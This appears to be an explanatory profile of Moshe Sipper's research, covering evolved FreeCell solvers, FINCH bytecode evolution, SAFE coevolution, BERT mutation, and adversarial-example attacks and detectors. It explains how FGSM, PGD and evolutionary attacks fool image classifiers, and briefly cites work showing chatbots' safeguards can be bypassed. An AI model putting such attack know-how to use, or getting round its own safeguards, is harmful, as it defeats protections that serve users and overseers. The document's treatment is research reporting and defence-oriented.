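In their entry form for the 2011 solver, *GA-FreeCell*, Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper wrote that it had beaten "all human players of FreeCell on record". They compared its win rate of 98.36% with the 97.61% of the "top human player" on the website freecell.net, but that player was top by number of games played. Their own paper ranked the solver ninth by win rate among people with more than 30,000 games. They were more candid two years later in their entry form for *Evolutionary Design of FreeCell Solvers*, where they acknowledged that the old solver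 was "still at a distance of a few humans from the very top".

The policy's win rate was only slightly higher than that of the best of the 83 people in the comparison, 99.65% against 99.33%, and they had played different random deals. At least two people have done better than the policy on the same 32,000 deals. According to Solitaire Laboratory, a site about card solitaire, Laura Ross of Nebraska solved all but five of them, and Noel Dingman of New York solved every one except the impossible deal. They may have needed many attempts at the hard ones, so the comparison with a program that takes three seconds is not fair, but it does show that the solver's advantage over the best people was speed.

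The computer baseline is also questionable. According to both entry forms, the evolved solver was better than any algorithm designed by humans. However, Online Solitaire's *Freecell and its unsolvable games* reports that a program by Don Woods solved all but 14 of a million random deals in 1994. At that rate, it would fail on fewer than one deal in 32,000. Online Solitaire is a games site giving a secondhand account, and Woods's program may have been much slower. Still, the account suggests that Heineman's solver was the best in the scientific literature but not the best overall.

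The experiment is much more convincing as a test of what evolution added to Heineman's method, because the search and the deals stayed the same and only the heuristic changed. But the group compared its evolved heuristics mainly with Heineman's and with one another, so some other way of tuning the nine weights might have done as well.

The 2014 study can't show whether the winners deserve the label, because it counts any entry that won an award as "necessarily human-competitive". It found that 37 of the 42 winners used genetic programming or genetic algorithms, but this is little evidence of how these compare with other kinds of AI, since the contest admits only evolutionary methods. The study also had no sample of failures to compare with the winners. Two of its authors, Sipper and Lee Spector, disclosed that they had won eight Humies between them and that Spector had also served as a judge.

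Its more useful observation is that many winners combined evolution with a lot of human expertise. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had proposed judging such systems by the ratio of artificial to human intelligence, A/I, so that a system scores well if people put little in and get a lot out. Sipper disagreed in his 2011 book *Evolved to Win*. He argued that researchers should put in as much knowledge as they can and then ask whether the machine adds something worthwhile:

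A − I ≥ M<sub>ε</sub>

M<sub>ε</sub> stands for a "meaningful epsilon", a gain that may be small in absolute terms but still matters, such as fitting 1% more transistors on a chip. None of the quantities has a unit, so the formula is a slogan, though a sensible one. The FreeCell solver looks poor by Koza's standard, because people supplied the search method and all nine formulas, but by Sipper's standard what counts is the 1,029 extra deals that the policy solved. His group also tried evolution with very little expert knowledge, and *More or Less* (Benbassat, Elyasaf and Sipper, 2012) reports that it worked well for several popular board games.

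### FINCH: evolving Java programs

The group had evolved its game players from building blocks chosen for each game. Sipper and his student Michael Orlov then tried a more general approach, directly evolving ordinary programs written in Java, a widely used programming language. They described their system, FINCH (Fertile Darwinian Bytecode Harvester), in *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* (2011). They entered FINCH in the 2010 Humies and did not win an award, but the Israel Science Foundation then funded the evolution of Java programs with $293,000 from 2011 to 2016, according to Sipper.

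Randomly spliced program text rarely runs, because it tends to have unmatched brackets or use variables that don't exist. FINCH avoids the grammar of the source text by working on bytecode, the simpler instructions that a compiler produces from a Java program.

Bytecode keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where values are added and removed at the top. The formula (x + 1) × y becomes the instructions push x, push 1, add, push y, multiply. "Add" replaces the top two values with their sum, and "multiply" replaces them with their product. Random cuts can still break a program like this. If crossover removes the first two instructions, the stack would be empty at "add," so Java won't run the program.

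FINCH therefore checks each exchange before making it. The new section must find the values it needs on the stack and leave the values that the following instructions need, all of the right types. Any variable it reads must already have a suitable value, and its jumps must stay within the section. In the example, FINCH could replace "push x, push 1, add" with "push z", because each leaves one number on the stack. The child would then compute z × y. FINCH would reject a section that leaves text, because "multiply" needs numbers.

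These checks ensure that the offspring can run, but selection still has to remove those that give wrong answers or loop forever. In one test, FINCH evolved a program that adds up all the numbers in a list, which requires a loop or a function that calls itself. It also solved problems in formula fitting, navigation, image classification and tic-tac-toe. These are small exercises with an obvious score, much simpler than the software that professional programmers write.

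Language models can now rewrite a program so that it usually still runs, which is what FINCH's checks were for. A system of this kind by Niki van Stein and colleagues won the silver award at the 2025 Humies. It combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm to produce new optimization methods. In board games, deep learning has overtaken evolved players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

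## What has he worked on since 2016, and what has he written about AI?

At the University of Pennsylvania, Sipper studied a general weakness of evolutionary algorithms, which is that the obvious fitness function may lead them away from the solution. His later research is about the weaknesses of trained neural networks and ways to combine these networks with evolutionary algorithms.

### SAFE: evolving the fitness function

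*New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot in a maze. The robot has to reach a goal square, and its fitness is measured by how close to the goal it ends up. A robot can stop very near the goal with a wall in between. To get any further, it would first have to move away, which lowers its fitness, so selection removes the robots that try. In the paper's experiments, a standard evolutionary algorithm always got stuck like this.

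An existing remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up where few others have. It explores well, but it does not reward a robot for staying at the goal after finding it.

SAFE (Solution And Fitness Evolution) coevolves two populations. One contains robot controllers, each a list of 16 numbers. The other contains objective functions, the formulas that score the robots. Each is a pair of weights between 0 and 1, which it uses to compute:

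score = a × closeness to the goal + b × novelty

Every function scores every robot, and a robot's fitness is the highest score it gets. Suppose one function counts only closeness and another counts only novelty, each with a weight of 1. A robot stuck behind the wall, with a closeness of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, gets a fitness of 0.9. A robot that has wandered into an unexplored corridor, with a closeness of 0.3 and a novelty of 0.8, gets 0.8. On closeness alone, the second robot would have got 0.3 and probably left no offspring.

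SAFE scores each objective function by how much it differs from the others, using the average distance between its pair of weights and the 15 nearest pairs, past or present. The robots' performance doesn't affect this score. Sipper and his colleagues call this "commensalistic" coevolution, after relationships in nature where one species benefits and the other is unaffected, as when mites ride on a fly.

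SAFE did far better in the mazes than the standard algorithm and compared well with novelty search. Sipper and colleagues also tried it on four standard test problems, each of which involves finding the best trade-offs between two conflicting goals. On three of the four, SAFE's results were clearly better than those from two recent studies by other groups.

The name slightly overstates what SAFE does, though. The objective functions evolve only to differ from one another, so SAFE doesn't learn which one suits a given maze. Each robot simply receives the highest score that any of the functions gives it. People also chose the two measures that the functions combine, closeness to the goal and novelty. Sipper and his colleagues presented the experiments as a proof of concept.

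A companion method, OMNIREP, coevolves candidate solutions with the rules for interpreting them. For example, a solution may be a string of 120 bits, and the rules a list of how many bits represent each of four numbers.

### Adversarial examples

Sipper and Raz Lapid, who is now at the Tel Aviv company DeepKeep, study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

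maximize ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ is larger than ε

Here f is the model and ℓ is its loss, which measures how wrong the answer is. A typical limit ε is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, which people rarely notice.

Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A very simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and output "cat" if the total is above zero. Moving every value by 0.03 in its harmful direction shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, which may well change the output. Deep networks are more complicated, but the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple and quick attack, exploits them in much the same way. It uses the gradient to find the harmful direction for each pixel, then changes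 all the pixel values at once. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this in many small steps.

Both attacks need access to the model's internals to compute the gradient. An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradient, so it can attack a model from outside. Lapid, Zvika Haramaty and Sipper published an evolutionary attack on image classifiers in 2022. Lapid, Eylon Mizrahi and Sipper then worked on natural-looking patches that mislead object detectors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists this work in its references as presented at a 2024 workshop, with proceedings published in 2026. In 2023, Lapid, Ron Langberg and Sipper showed that attackers can bypass chatbots' safeguards. ML Anthology lists their paper under a 2024 workshop.

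### Detecting an attack

Sipper's group also works on defence. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes a detector called U-CAN, which uses the layers of a neural network. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. If an attacked picture of a cat is classified as a dog, its numbers should look unusual for either animal in at least one layer.

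U-CAN leaves the original model unchanged and attaches a small network to each of several layers. Each small network compresses its layer's output into a few hundred numbers and scales them so that every image becomes a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre on that sphere, and training moves each point towards its own class's centre and away from the others.

To make the classes compact, training adds a fixed margin to the angle between a point and its own centre. With a margin of 30 degrees, for example, a point 20 degrees from its centre counts as 50 degrees away, so the network has to place it well inside its class instead of just over the border. Clean images then form tight clusters, and attacked images tend to fall outside them. An existing detection method uses the points to flag attacked images. The extra networks train only on clean images, so the defender doesn't need examples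 of attacks.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN on three sets of images: CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes; 13,751 photographs of 45 kinds of mammal; and six classes from the large ImageNet collection. They used three models and four attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and AutoAttack combines several methods.

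They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the average F1, in percent, for the stronger of two attack settings (ε = 16/255). The first three detectors are earlier methods. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the model's output changes. Deep k-nearest neighbours compares the image with stored clean ones, layer by layer. Deep neural rejection adds classifiers to several layers and looks for disagreement.

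| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 85.8 | 85.9 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 77.8 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 69.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| U-CAN with nearest neighbours | 83.0 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| U-CAN with neural rejection | 84.6 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

These scores look better than they are, because a detector that flags every image gets 66.7 if half the images are attacked. Deep neural rejection scored about that on every test with one model, a vision transformer. With another model, on the ImageNet classes, it scored about 99 against three of the four attacks, and adding U-CAN lowered this to between 91 and 97. U-CAN's advantage is therefore that it works fairly well on every model, though an older method sometimes works better.

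The detector would probably do worse in practice. Mizrahi and colleagues picked the best alarm threshold separately for each combination of attack, model and images, but a defender doesn't know which attack will be used. Real attacks are also rare. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images has an F1 of 90 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, but if one image in 1,000 is an attack, about 99% of its alarms are false.

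The most serious objection is that attackers who know about the detector could design images to get past it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods this way in 2017, and Mizrahi and colleagues report no test of this kind. The limitation they discuss is slow training.

A second detector from the same year deals with adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that mislead a model when they appear in a scene. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch freely but can't alter the rest of the image. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) built a database of known patches and attacked images. Their system divides a new image into a grid, finds the stored patches most similar to each part, and passes them to a model that handles both images and text. The model then determines whether the new image contains a patch.

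They tested it on 873 photographs of real printed patches. Given four examples, Google's Gemini 2.0 was right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on patch size, and the best open model was right 92% to 96% of the time. Without examples, Gemini was right only 56% to 63% of the time, worse than an existing method that needs none (65% to 71%). Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from the examples, and Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on a representative database. A kind of patch not represented there would be a harder test.

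### Are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks harder to attack?

Another defence is to use a model that is harder to fool. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), a recent design, looked promising. A KAN learns a curve for each connection between units, where an ordinary network learns a single number for the connection's strength. The idea comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. For example, multiplication can be built from sums, differences and squaring, because x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

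Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) suggest in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that a KAN may leave an attacker less to exploit because it divides its work among many simple curves, which may keep its Lipschitz constant L low. If a model's input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most L times as much.

The best result was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under a PGD attack, a large KAN designed for images classified 31% of the digits correctly, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network of similar size. Without the attack, both classified over 99% correctly.

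The advantage did not carry over to harder images. On CIFAR-10 both networks fell to zero under the same attack, and on ten classes from ImageNet the ordinary network kept 0.8% and the KAN zero. Even on MNIST, the result depended on the design. In the older, fully connected type of network, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, the large KAN kept 1.6% and the ordinary network 4.8%. Alter and colleagues conclude that large KANs are markedly more robust, but their figures support this only for some designs, attacks and images, which is not enough to justify relying on a KAN for security.

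### BERT mutation: a language model inside evolution

Sipper's other current line of work uses deep learning to improve evolution itself. Mutation in genetic programming is usually random, and most changes do no good. Shem-Tov, Sipper and Elyasaf (2025), in *BERT Mutation*, have a neural network suggest the changes. BERT is a type of language model that learns by filling in missing words in sentences, and a program can also have blanks. For example, from the formula

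(2.2 − (x / 11)) + (7 × cos(y))

the algorithm might remove two numbers and a multiplication sign:

(# − (x / #)) + (7 # cos(y))

The network and the algorithm then fill the blanks one at a time. For each blank, the network assigns a probability to every possible replacement, taking the earlier replacements into account, and the algorithm draws one at random according to those probabilities. The algorithm allows only replacements that fit, so the third blank can receive a plus sign but not a number.

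The network learns by reinforcement because nobody knows the right answer here, whereas an ordinary language model learns from text in which the missing word is known. Its reward is the fitness of the new program minus that of the old one, and choices that led to improvements become more likely. The algorithm already computes these fitness values, so the training needs no extra tests of programs. The network has three layers, which is very small for a language model, and it learns during the run, whereas a chatbot is trained beforehand on a large body of text.

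Shem-Tov and colleagues compared BERT mutation with other kinds of mutation on 18 tests that involved fitting formulas to data, sorting data into two classes, and guiding a simulated ant to food. BERT mutation came first in all 18. It also beat a version in which a commercial chatbot model proposed the mutations, except on the ant problem, where the programs were too long for the chatbot version to run.

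*Deep Learning-Based Operators for Evolutionary Algorithms* (Shem-Tov, Sipper and Elyasaf, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported gains that varied widely between problems. The average error in predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section was 7.76, against 13.20 for the next best method. For the strength of concrete, it was 11.42 against 12.34.

BERT mutation added about 0.2 seconds per generation in formula fitting and classification. In the 2024 experiments this more than doubled the time per generation, from about 0.15 to 0.33 seconds, though Shem-Tov and colleagues call the increase slight. A comparison over equal numbers of generations therefore favours BERT mutation. When the researchers compared the methods at equal running times, BERT mutation was still ahead after 20 to 120 seconds. Where testing a program takes minutes, as in a long simulation, the extra time would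 hardly matter.

The method's main limit is that the network can read only programs up to a fixed length, and extending that length makes it slower. *GESR* (2026), a paper by other researchers, also uses BERT to guide mutation, in this case to find formulas that fit data. It includes a proof that guiding mutation this way is more efficient than mutating at random.

The 2025 paper on BERT mutation credits Eliad Shem-Tov and Achiya Elyasaf with the idea, and Sipper only with reviewing and editing the text.

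### Writing about AI

Sipper wrote about talking machines long before chatbots were common. In *What Use Is a Turing Chatterbox?* (2000) and *Intelligence Is Not Enough* (2001), he and Edmund Ronald asked what use a machine would be if it passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They answered that once machines take part in social dealings, unsettled issues of trust and responsibility may matter more than how well the machines reason.

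One objection is that people can benefit from a talking machine without settling these issues, because they can often check its work, for example by comparing a summary with the original. The objection is weaker for medical or legal advice, which most users can't check and for which they would normally hold a professional responsible.

His book *Machine Nature* (2002) introduced general readers to bio-inspired computing, the field he worked in at Lausanne. In 2017 he wrote about the future of AI again, in editorials with Jason Moore. In one, they proposed evolutionary computation as AI's next major transition. Another was about people and AI working together.

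The prediction about evolution has not held up well so far. The biggest advances since 2017 have come from large neural networks that learn by following gradients. Evolution is used alongside these networks, as in systems where a language model writes programs and selection keeps the best, but it has not replaced them as the main method. BERT mutation itself uses a neural network to improve evolution.

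Sipper has since written about human-level AI in a 2022 article, *Artificial General Intelligence: Pressure Cooker or Crucible?*, and about AI more broadly in essays on Medium. He states no position in his biography or on his books pages on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His research on attacks and defences relates to AI safety, but it concerns whether models make mistakes under attack, not what goals they might pursue.

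AI also appears in his fiction. Sipper's books page describes *E-VIL* as a thriller about ancient myths and a rogue superintelligence, part of a series in which a human and a non-human, Loew and Golem, fight evil. In an older version of the page, he recommends *Juan Farin: An LLM Awakens* to readers curious about AI and science fiction. According to his undated biography, he has written 17 books, including both fiction and science, and more than 220 research publications.
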